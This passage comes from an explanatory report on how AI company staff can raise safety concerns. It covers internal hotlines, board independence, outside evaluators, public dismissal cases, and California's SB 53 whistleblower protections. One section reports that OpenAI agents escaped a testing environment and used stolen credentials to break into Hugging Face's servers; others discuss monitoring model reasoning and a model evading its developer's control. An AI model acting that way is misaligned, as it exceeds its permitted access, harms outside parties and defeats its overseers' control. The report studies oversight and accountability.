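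The quarterly duty closes part of the gap in OpenAI's own policy. Compliance may decide that a safety concern does not merit the board's attention, but if the report falls under SB 53, the directors must still see it in a quarterly summary. The law also requires monthly updates even where the company's policy sets no deadline. It helps the employee to say in the report that it concerns a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53, because a vaguer message may look like an ordinary disagreement over policy. A quarterly summary may come too late in an urgent case, so the employee would have to ask Compliance to alert the directors at once, or write to them directly.

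LawAI points out that SB 53 does not define "reasonable", so a company could put the channel in the hands of its in-house lawyers, whose professional duty is to the company, or of an executive who might be accused in a report. It also criticizes the law for setting no rules on keeping reports confidential.

It also does not bar a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. If a company lets only covered employees use the channel, a report must have come from that limited group, and its contents may narrow the group further. If only six people have seen a particular test result, a report that quotes it offers little anonymity, while one that leaves it out may be too vague to investigate. Employees therefore have to assume that the company could work out who they are, and rely on the law against retaliation rather than on secrecy.

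SB 53 lets employees use the channel to give early, uncertain warnings, but it does not fully protect them from retaliation for doing so. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but to be protected they must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists. For example, someone might be sincerely alarmed by a single odd result that a competent colleague would have recognised as a measurement error. That employee may use the channel, but if managers identify and demote them, the employee may have no claim under SB 53.

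California's general whistleblower law also protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to someone with authority to investigate it, and LawAI thinks this probably covers reports through the SB 53 channel. It is less clear whether companies must let staff who are not covered employees use that channel. SB 53 does not cover contractors, although AI companies rely on them for some safety testing. Contractors at OpenAI would have to depend on the company's own policy.

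### What research on hotlines has found

Most people who report wrongdoing start with their employer. In a 2011 national survey of workers by the Ethics Resource Center, an American non-profit, 18% of those who had reported misconduct had ever taken it outside the company, and 84% of that group had tried to report it internally first. AIWI cites a figure from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, that 75% of whistleblowers went to their company first. That figure covers only people who later contacted a regulator, so it leaves out everyone who was satisfied with the company's answer or gave up.

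These figures suggest that whistleblowers do not typically rush to outsiders, but they do not show whether the internal attempts were adequate. A passing remark to a supervisor and a detailed memo to the directors both count as reporting internally. Neither figure comes from AI companies, and most of the cases probably involved more familiar misconduct, such as fraud or harassment.

A busy hotline might be a sign of a badly run company or of one whose staff trust it. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, uses records from a large hotline provider to compare the volume of reports at roughly a thousand listed American companies with each company's later legal troubles. Companies whose report volume was one standard deviation higher (well above the typical level) had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits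 and paid about 20% less in settlements over three years.

The study does not prove that the hotlines prevented lawsuits, since companies that encourage reporting may be better managed in other ways. It also measured legal costs, which are a poor guide to a harm that has never happened before. Given its findings, an AI company should not offer an unused hotline as proof that its staff have no concerns.

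Some hotlines do not work. For *Paper versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School contacted the hotlines of about 250 companies, posing as someone with a concern. About a fifth had some obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone number or a broken web link. Someone reviewing an AI company employee's case can likewise check whether the hotline worked when the employee used it and whether anyone replied.

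### How independent the boards are

Directors can overrule executives, but they help an employee only if they learn of the problem and are willing to oppose those executives. At most leading AI companies, founders strongly influence who sits on the board.

OpenAI's recent history shows the limits of formal authority. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors responsible lost their seats. When OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, Altman was one of its members, so an employee who complained to it about one of his decisions would have been complaining partly to him. In June 2024 the company described the committee as led by directors and by "safety leaders from the company", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

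Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. In October 2025, OpenAI restructured, placing its business in a for-profit company controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the committee belongs to the foundation and can require safety measures, including halting a model's release. Kolter does not sit on the for-profit company's board, but when OpenAI restructured, every other foundation director did, including Altman. The committee therefore has the power to act on an employee's safety concern, and its chair is separate from the business, but most of his fellow directors also oversee the company's commercial success.

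Employees have no guaranteed way to bring a concern to this committee. After OpenAI fired them in autumn 2026, three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to the committee and to two advisory bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they appealed to the recipients' responsibility for overseeing safety. Before the dismissals, Balesni had been discussing with board members and senior executives limits on AI systems that are hard to monitor, and understood that senior people supported the work. Some staff can evidently reach directors informally, but that does not guarantee an answer.

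At Anthropic, by contrast, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public kept that power but gave the seven co-founders control of most other votes. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), a single share, held through a company the founders own, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the directors the trust elects. The founders lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

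For an employee, who chooses the directors matters more than the founders' 50.1% of shareholder votes, because directors can replace a chief executive or stop a release. By that measure, Anthropic's board is better protected from its executives than most. But an amendment can change the trust's power, and the trustees, who choose directors but don't run the company, may know little about a disputed test result unless a director or an employee tells them. The founders also hold senior jobs, so the executives whose decision an employee is questioning may be among the people who control most shareholder votes.

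Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, so its staff would ultimately appeal to Alphabet's board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of Alphabet's votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes and is its chairman and chief executive. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Directors at these companies have legal duties and can still disagree with a founder, but they know that the founder can replace them. A complaint about a decision that Zuckerberg or Musk made personally would go to a board that he largely controls.

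Employees of listed companies have one direct route to directors. American securities law requires the board's audit committee to have a procedure for receiving their confidential, anonymous complaints about accounting and auditing. The requirement covers Alphabet and Meta, and now Anthropic. A warning about a dangerous model would qualify only if it also concerned the company's accounts, for example because executives had hidden a costly incident from investors.

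### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both began placing outside researchers inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have access much like an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto these but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all test or study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

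Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, and said their role includes reporting incidents and checking that a company keeps its safety commitments. An employee might reasonably see them as the ideal people to tell, because they understand the technology, already have access to confidential material, and do not report to the company's managers.

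It is unclear whether staff may take concerns to outside evaluators. The published terms mainly cover what evaluators can see and publish. SB 53's list of recipients does not include METR researchers, so an employee who confides in one cannot count on protection under that law. LawAI adds that the statute does not protect evaluators from retaliation, which could matter if a company ended its agreement with an organisation that took up a staff complaint.

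OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers has made the uncertainty worse. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, and defended the firings as a response to an alleged "breach of trust" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). Korbak and colleagues deny that their contact with outsiders went beyond what their jobs required. They asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations. Until a company does so, an employee's safest course is to ask for written permission before discussing a concern with an evaluator, or to raise it in a meeting the company has arranged for that purpose.

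The evaluators' independence is also disputed. SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges therefore thinks METR would fail the independence rules for accountants.

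In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", meaning the possibility that its models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic could have vetoed the review under the terms then in force, but it removed nothing.

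Under the new terms, Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made the redactions. An evaluator can therefore tell the public that something is wrong but may be unable to show the evidence. Evaluators also cannot order a company to change course.

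A METR researcher who can see both an alarming test result and the safeguard that addresses it could quickly catch an employee's mistake. If the researcher agrees that the danger is real, the employee has better grounds for going to the board or a regulator.

The White House is pushing more companies towards outside scrutiny. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. One of the accord's four commitments is to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but breaking them carries no legal penalty. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) criticises the accord for letting companies share only what they choose.

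Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters. The White House set that deadline on 3 December, along with a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for the companies' internal controls. The December deadline could give staff at Meta and xAI an internal team to approach and an outside auditor who might listen, but it does not by itself require the teams or auditors to receive staff reports or protect the people who make them. The January standards could require both if their drafters count the handling of staff concerns as an internal control.

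## What has happened to staff who raised concerns

A company's written promise not to retaliate does not show how it will act when an employee relies on that promise. Since 2024, a handful of cases at OpenAI and one at xAI have become public in enough detail to follow what concerns employees raised, who heard them, how those people responded and what happened next. In most of these cases, the company and the employee disagree about why it ended as it did.

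### Daniel Kokotajlo and the exit agreement

Kokotajlo worked on OpenAI's governance and safety teams for two years, mainly on forecasting. He believed the company was fairly close to artificial general intelligence and not ready for it. He told Fortune (2024) that staff who tried to publish research on the risks faced a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying teams had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. His doubts began before the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, and they grew when three safety-minded directors left the board afterwards.

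Little is public about what he told his managers. In April 2024 he announced his resignation on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. On 11 May he added that he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement and expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. According to AIWI, the agreement banned both criticism and any acknowledgement that the agreement existed. By refusing to sign, he kept his right to criticise OpenAI, but he was still bound by the confidentiality promise he had made on joining.

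OpenAI responded only after the press took an interest. The journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox on 17 May, and later said that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Altman announced that OpenAI would not cancel anyone's vested equity. The company also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreements and promised to release former staff from it, except where the clause was mutual.

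OpenAI says it never cancelled any vested shares. That may be true, but a threat can silence people even if no one carries it out. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the provisions for taking back equity. Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on them, and the two accounts still conflict.

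In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements illegally stopped staff from warning regulators. On 1 August, Republican senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, that he feared the agreements were stifling protected disclosures (Grassley, 2024). Neither the SEC nor OpenAI has disclosed whether any action followed.

On the last-resort condition, Kokotajlo's case is strong evidence only that a contract could block lawful public criticism and that a week of publicity could lift that restriction. OpenAI changed the agreement but not the pace of development that had led him to resign. The case provides almost no evidence about whether a manager or director would have given a specific warning a proper hearing.

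### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

Another OpenAI case from 2024 involved a staff member who took a concern to the board. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on a safety team, wrote a memo about what he saw as the company's poor cybersecurity. By his account, which the blogger thezvi summarised in *OpenAI #8*, the company did not respond, and he sent the memo to the directors after a major security incident. He says OpenAI reprimanded him for doing so and later dismissed him, telling him that he would have kept his job if not for the memo.

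OpenAI said it fired Aschenbrenner for leaking. At the time, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had dismissed a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for the same reason, but they did not establish what either man had leaked. Aschenbrenner maintains that the material he shared contained nothing secret and that sharing it was normal practice at OpenAI.

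If his account is right, he lost his job partly for taking a step that De George's criteria require before an employee goes outside the company. If OpenAI's is right, he raised a concern and separately broke a rule. Both could be true, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each contributed to his dismissal.

### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

Kim's case is the most detailed, but the details come from his side of a lawsuit. Kim (2026) alleges in *Complaint*, filed in a California court on 9 June 2026, that xAI dismissed him for reporting practices he believed were unlawful. He joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty staff, and reported to Jimmy Ba, a co-founder, from December 2024.

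Kim says he first complained that the company gave safety too few people and too little support in December 2024, after the release of an image generator. In January 2025 he warned that Grok, xAI's chatbot, could give usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. In July he proposed stronger tests for biological risks and training the model to refuse dangerous questions. He also studied how Grok treated different racial groups and alleges he found that it systematically discriminated.

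He took these concerns to many people, including Ba, the head of a research team, and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser. In August 2025 he sent a written report on discrimination to the legal department and presented his findings to its head. On 12 September he briefed Elon Musk.

According to Kim, Ba and Musk gave very different answers. Ba told him that "AI safety is useless" and had earlier said that AI would kill everyone anyway. Musk expected xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, and wondered aloud whether Ba understood how the company evaluated them. Ba dismissed Kim three days after that meeting, shortly before a planned presentation to the company's leaders.

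According to Kim, Ba said the reason for the dismissal was that the safety project was "not working out". Kim called Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks said there was no basis for the dismissal. Hendrycks later told Kim that Ba had kept changing the reason. That night Kim messaged Musk to ask for his job back and got no reply. Kim alleges that xAI also wanted to stop his shares from vesting.

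The complaint gives xAI's side only through Ba's reported words, so the central question of whether Ba acted because of the warnings is still open. The two sides also disagree about why Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. xAI blamed bad code, while Kim blames clumsy instructions that the company wrote to correct a supposed political bias instead of retraining the model.

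Kim presents later events as proof that he was right. He sued months after a global uproar over people using Grok to digitally undress others, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). The uproar supports his general complaint about weak safeguards, but the specific dangers he says he raised were weapons and racial bias, not sexual images.

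If the allegations are true, Kim had gone almost as far inside the company as anyone could, and the internal route was weak because the manager he was complaining about could dismiss him. But the same allegations make it hard to call the whole route futile, because Musk had listened three days earlier, and one unanswered message on the night of a dismissal does not amount to a considered refusal to look at the safety problem.

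### Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal in January 2026

Beiermeister, the vice president who led product policy at OpenAI, opposed the company's planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT produce more explicit material, and raised concerns about child safety. Which executives or directors heard her objections is not public. OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026 and continued preparing the feature.

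OpenAI told a vice president who opposed its "adult mode" that it was firing her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026), which drew on the Wall Street Journal. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised.

Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, stress that the dismissal came within weeks of her objections, but they concede that almost nobody could prove it was retaliation. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a head of product policy objects to product plans as part of the job, so a dismissal in almost any month would follow some objection. OpenAI's explanation is also hard to check, because companies keep discrimination complaints confidential. The case therefore doesn't prove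 that objecting at OpenAI is dangerous or that it is safe.

### Two warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI first disclosed the incident on 21 July, after Hugging Face announced the breach. In a letter dated 10 August, members of the House of Representatives complained that OpenAI had taken several days to detect the incident (Rep. Casar's office, 2026).

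Two OpenAI employees had warned executives about a weakness of this kind months earlier, saying that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes this account, which comes from a later letter by House Democrats citing the New York Times.

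The lawmakers noted that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered their August letter. On 29 October the company reported that, in a replay of the incident, its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. That suggests the two employees were right that better monitoring would help. It is not proof, because the people who built the new monitors already knew what had gone wrong.

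This is the most informative of these cases about whether a channel works. The warning was about a specific practice and reached people with the power to change it, and they answered. Their reply addressed the schedule and did not dispute the facts, so it gave the employees no reason to think they had made a mistake. A reviewer could fairly conclude that pressing the same executives again would have achieved little.

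The conclusion does not apply to the rest of the company. It is not known whether the two later used the Integrity Line or wrote to the Safety and Security Committee. The warning also looks better in hindsight, because executives hear many warnings and the ones that come to nothing do not appear in letters from Congress.

### The dismissal of Balesni, Korbak and Wang

The dispute over these three researchers is the best documented and the hardest to classify. They shared a concern about declining monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing, chiefly by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Korbak had worked on why it fell in OpenAI's Astra models. Jasmine Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Mikita Balesni was seeking commitments from several companies not to build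 models whose reasoning people cannot read.

They raised the matter with colleagues, board members, senior executives and people at other organisations, and met little open resistance on the substance. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said publicly that he wanted to prevent a race into models that nobody can monitor. But Koch and his co-authors point out that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after that statement and acknowledged that it was harder to monitor.

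OpenAI dismissed all three around 1 October 2026, two days after Brockman signed the White House accord. It did not give them the same reason:

- Korbak, METR's contact for the Hugging Face investigation, says that OpenAI told him by word of mouth that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing.
- Balesni says that in his exit call OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property.
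- Wang says that the reason was her access to an executive's email.

Korbak, Balesni and Wang have each defended their conduct. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company was still making up the investigation's rules as it went along, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang says she had been given access to the recruiting inbox and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it failed to do so. She says that when she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

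The three also denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site, which had reported on new designs that would make models harder to monitor. They said they had no motive because the article hurt Balesni's negotiations with other companies. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them.

OpenAI gave a different account. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations.

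According to later press reports, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found self-deleting chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research. Neither side had volunteered this. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) said the company suspected a leak of model designs to an outside expert. It added that police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, which may explain why the company was nervous.

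Using disappearing messages may or may not be a sign of misconduct. A company with trade secrets to protect has reason to worry when staff discuss work with an outsider without leaving a record. But many people use the setting for privacy, and its use doesn't show what the messages contained. OpenAI had also invited Redwood, among other organisations, to examine the breach, so some contact with Redwood's staff was expected, though that did not entitle Greenblatt to other secrets. Without the messages, it is hard for the researchers to clear themselves or for OpenAI to prove its case.

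The researchers have some good grounds for calling the reasons pretexts. OpenAI has published no specific example of a secret that any of them disclosed, and Korbak says he did not get one in private either. Dismissing three people with a shared cause on separate grounds in the same week also invites suspicion. The summary of Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) notes that the three had been fighting to let outsiders look in.

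OpenAI's actions may also have innocent explanations. A company can rarely describe a leaked secret in public without spreading it further, and lawyers usually advise against discussing dismissals. The researchers accept that the rules were unclear, so OpenAI may have sincerely believed they had broken them. In that case, the dismissals might have been unfair but would not have been retaliation.

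It is also doubtful that the three were whistleblowers in the usual sense. If, as they insist, they never passed confidential information outside OpenAI, they had not reported wrongdoing to anyone outside it. Their letter does not mention a complaint through the Integrity Line. The case is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI treats formal reports.

The researchers predicted that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI has not done so, as its November agreements included one with METR. They also predicted that colleagues would become afraid to speak. Wang wrote that the message to those who remained was that they "could be next, without being told why". This second prediction is harder to check, because frightened employees are the least likely to say publicly that they are afraid.

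### The letters from Congress

The dismissals drew in politicians who were already pressing OpenAI about the breach. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had led dozens of members of Congress in writing to OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August. Both companies replied, but his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) called the replies inadequate. In a follow-up to Altman, Casar complained that OpenAI had not said whether it would guarantee against a recurrence, and asked for full answers by 15 September. Senator Richard Blumenthal demanded records and objected to reported steps by OpenAI to limit independent accountability, according to his office's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*.

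On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote again, this time about the "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups and oversight bodies, and asked it to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. They requested answers to their 11 sets of questions by 13 November.

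It is unclear whether OpenAI answered by then or whether any of the three has brought a legal claim. Individual members of Congress cannot force a company to reply, but an answer to the question about other dismissals would be especially useful because it would show whether these cases are exceptions.

Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the episode showed that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That claim is slightly too strong for the breach, which Hugging Face announced and METR and Redwood described in a published report. It fairly describes the dismissals, since OpenAI holds nearly all the evidence and has released almost none.

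### What a few public cases leave out

These cases are a poor sample of how AI companies handle safety concerns, because they reached the public when someone lost a job, refused a contract, sued or talked to a reporter. A researcher who persuades a manager to run another week of tests has no reason to call a newspaper, and a confidentiality clause would forbid it. Suppose one company resolves 95 of every 100 safety concerns properly and another resolves 50. Each might produce one or two public disputes a year, so an outsider would struggle to tell which company handles concerns better.

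The sample also leaves out staff who never spoke publicly. Hundreds of people may have signed OpenAI's exit agreement before Kokotajlo refused, and the agreement forbade them to mention it, so outsiders did not know its terms for years. Employees who raised a concern, got no answer and gave up are missing too. A company with no public disputes may therefore have a good process, or it may be keeping its staff quiet.

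There is also some evidence that staff can raise concerns without retaliation. Daniel Ziegler, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2021 and later helped organise the 2024 open letter, told the Associated Press that he had not feared speaking out internally in those years, as Newsday reported, though he worried about the commercial pressure that came later. Neel Nanda signed the same letter under his own name while working at Google DeepMind, and still leads a research team there. OpenAI did not dismiss en masse the 394 employees who signed the July 2026 petition for a slower pace. Open disagreement about the general direction of AI seems safer for staff than a dispute about what they said to an outsider.

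A survey could correct for much of this. It would need to ask a random sample of staff whether they had held a serious safety concern in the past year, whether and with whom they had raised it, how long an answer took, whether the answer dealt with the evidence, and whether they had suffered for raising it. An independent body would need to run the survey, since people who fear their employer will not answer its questions honestly, and even then the most frightened might not respond. AIWI has evidence that many AI employees do not know or trust their company's policy, but this covers only what staff expect to happen, and a channel can work better or worse than they expect.

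The companies already have some of the missing figures. OpenAI's Compliance team could publish how many safety concerns it received, how many led to a change and how long they took, without identifying anyone. Until companies release such figures, a public case is useful mainly to someone in a very similar position. The two unheeded warnings about monitoring are relevant to an OpenAI employee with another complaint about rushed tests, especially if the same executives would decide it. They are much less relevant to someone at Anthropic, or to an OpenAI employee whose report would go to the Safety and Security Committee.

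## Reporting to California authorities

There is no public evidence that any of the staff dismissed by OpenAI or xAI had first reported a concern to California's attorney general. Most of them would have had little reason to before 2026, because state law protected a report about a dangerous AI model only if the company had broken a law. SB 53 has since widened that protection, but how much it helps depends on the employee's job, the kind of danger and the company's size.

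### Section 1102.5 and section 1107.1

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of federal, state or local law. They can report to a government agency, to a person with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Employers may not adopt policies that stop staff from making such reports. The state's working group on AI left this statute out of its 2025 draft report, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) pointed out to the group that the statute already applied to AI companies.

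Section 1102.5 was of little use to AI staff, however, because hardly any law governed how a company tested or released a model. SB 53 changed that in January 2026. The statute, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. It also requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents to the state, and it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer that ignores its own framework therefore breaks the law, and any of its employees, including an accountant or a product engineer, can report that under section 1102.5. LawAI considers this SB 53's major success.

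SB 53 also added section 1107.1 to the Labor Code. It protects covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has complied with every law. Outside the company, the report must go to the attorney general or to a "federal authority". The law does not define that term, and LawAI doubts that it includes members of Congress. Section 1107.1 therefore may not protect an employee who briefs a senator's office about such a danger when the company has broken no law.

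Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The rest of the statute suggests it means California's, because it lets covered employees use a hotline that the state attorney general runs and requires that office to tell the legislature each year about the reports it has reviewed.

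Both sections use the "reasonable cause to believe" standard, which LawAI calls friendly to whistleblowers. Luskin thinks SB 53 is harder to satisfy than most whistleblower laws because the employee needs grounds to believe the risk is foreseeable, material and very large. These views are compatible because the standard of belief is ordinary, but section 1107.1 requires the employee to believe much more about the risk.

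Neither section expressly protects public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. Who receives a report can matter more than what it contains. An employee who sends a test report to the attorney general may be fully protected, but probably has no protection if they give it to a campaign group instead, even if the group forwards it to the attorney general that afternoon.

### Which dangers qualify

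Besides setting the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, SB 53 requires the harm to come from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human supervision, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
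- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves out some very large harms. If a criminal directs a model to shut down a power grid, a human is supervising the attack, so LawAI concludes that the danger does not qualify, however large the harm. If a model helped many people commit separate poisonings, hundreds might die without any one incident passing the threshold. Shareholder losses do not count as property damage.

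The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin objects that lawful government activity can be dangerous too, citing atomic bomb tests in Nevada. The exclusion would probably apply to a Google employee's fears about what the Pentagon will do with the company's models. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract, which could further limit reports about classified work.

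### Which companies and employees the law covers

Section 1107.1 applies only to frontier developers, which are hard to identify because companies rarely publish how much computing power they use. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI from public information. xAI's revenue was then too small for it to count as a large frontier developer, but that has probably changed now that it belongs to SpaceX, because the statute combines the revenue of companies under common control. Google and Meta earn far more than the $500 million a year required of a large frontier developer, so whether they qualify depends only on computing power.

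Whether Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53 is less clear than it seemed. When the company supported the bill in 2025, it said the law would apply to it. But on 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. A company becomes a frontier developer if it trains even one model above that threshold, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Kaplan's use of "most" suggests that Anthropic has probably trained such a model, but does not confirm it.

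If Anthropic is a frontier developer, its staff's reporting rights depend on the model. The duties to publish transparency reports and follow a framework apply only to frontier models, those above the computing power threshold. Section 1107.1 refers to a danger from any "foundation model", a broader term with no minimum computing power. A safety researcher at Anthropic could therefore report a catastrophic danger from a smaller Claude model to the attorney general, but could not report the lack of a transparency report for that model as a violation, because SB 53 does not require one.

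The threshold may change, but only the legislature can change the definition. By 1 January 2027 the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, and its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invites comments on them. Kaplan's figures are a strong argument for an update, because they indicate that computing power no longer separates the most capable models from the rest.

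Every frontier developer must notify covered employees of their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by sending each of them a written notice every year and having them acknowledge it. An employee who has received the individual notice therefore has good evidence that the company regards them as covered. The company may also regard employees as covered without having sent them one, because it may have posted a notice instead or neglected its duty.

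LawAI notes that these protections are part of California's labour law, so they cover only employees whose contracts fall under it. Most Google DeepMind staff in London would have to rely on British law instead.

### Three people who see the same danger

Suppose a large frontier developer is about to release a model that gave expert-level help with a nerve agent during testing, and the filter that should block such requests often fails. The test team estimates that a single attack could kill 60 people. The company has complied with its published framework, but the framework's pass mark is too lenient to catch the problem. A safety researcher, a security engineer and a contractor have read the results, and nobody has told any authority.

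The safety researcher ran the tests and is responsible for assessing this kind of risk, so the researcher is almost certainly a covered employee. Section 1107.1 protects a report to the attorney general about the danger itself.

The security engineer, who protects the model's weights from theft, may or may not be covered. SB 53's list of critical safety incidents includes unauthorised access to model weights that causes injury or property loss. LawAI points out that, on a broad reading, anyone working on information security is responsible for addressing that risk. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, and courts may have to decide which applies. If the engineer is covered, the protection also extends to the nerve agent report, because section 1107.1 does not limit covered employees to reporting dangers within their own duties.

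The contractor who spent months trying to get past the filter may understand the results best, but neither section protects contractors. LawAI suggests that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that they are really an employee, but that argument is a weak basis for risking a livelihood.

If the researcher instead estimated 40 deaths, section 1107.1 would protect them only if the expected serious injuries brought the total above 50. LawAI criticises this threshold, noting that a risk of 49 deaths apparently does not justify a report to the government. But a nerve agent attack that killed 40 people would probably badly injure many others, and 20 serious injuries would bring the total to 60. An employee who reports only the expected deaths may therefore understate their case. The researcher would also keep the protection if they had good grounds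 for estimating 60 deaths and the true figure was 40.

Finally, if the framework forbids releasing any model with this ability unless the filter works, the company is breaking the law by releasing it, however many casualties are likely. Both employees can report the violation, and the engineer no longer needs to be a covered employee to do so.

| | 60 deaths expected, no law broken | 40 deaths or serious injuries in total, no law broken | Company breaches its own framework |
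|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Protected under section 1107.1 | Not protected | Protected under both sections |
| Security engineer | Protected only if a covered employee | Not protected | Protected under section 1102.5 |
| Contractor | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

The table covers only these two statutes. Luskin points out that California courts also let employees sue over a dismissal that violates public policy. An employee fired after warning of 40 casualties might bring such a claim, but a court would first have to decide which public policy the dismissal violated.

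An employee who plans to report a lawful danger should first read the company's framework closely to see whether the company has breached it. A breach is easier to prove than a forecast of mass casualties, and more employees can safely report one.

### What the protection is worth

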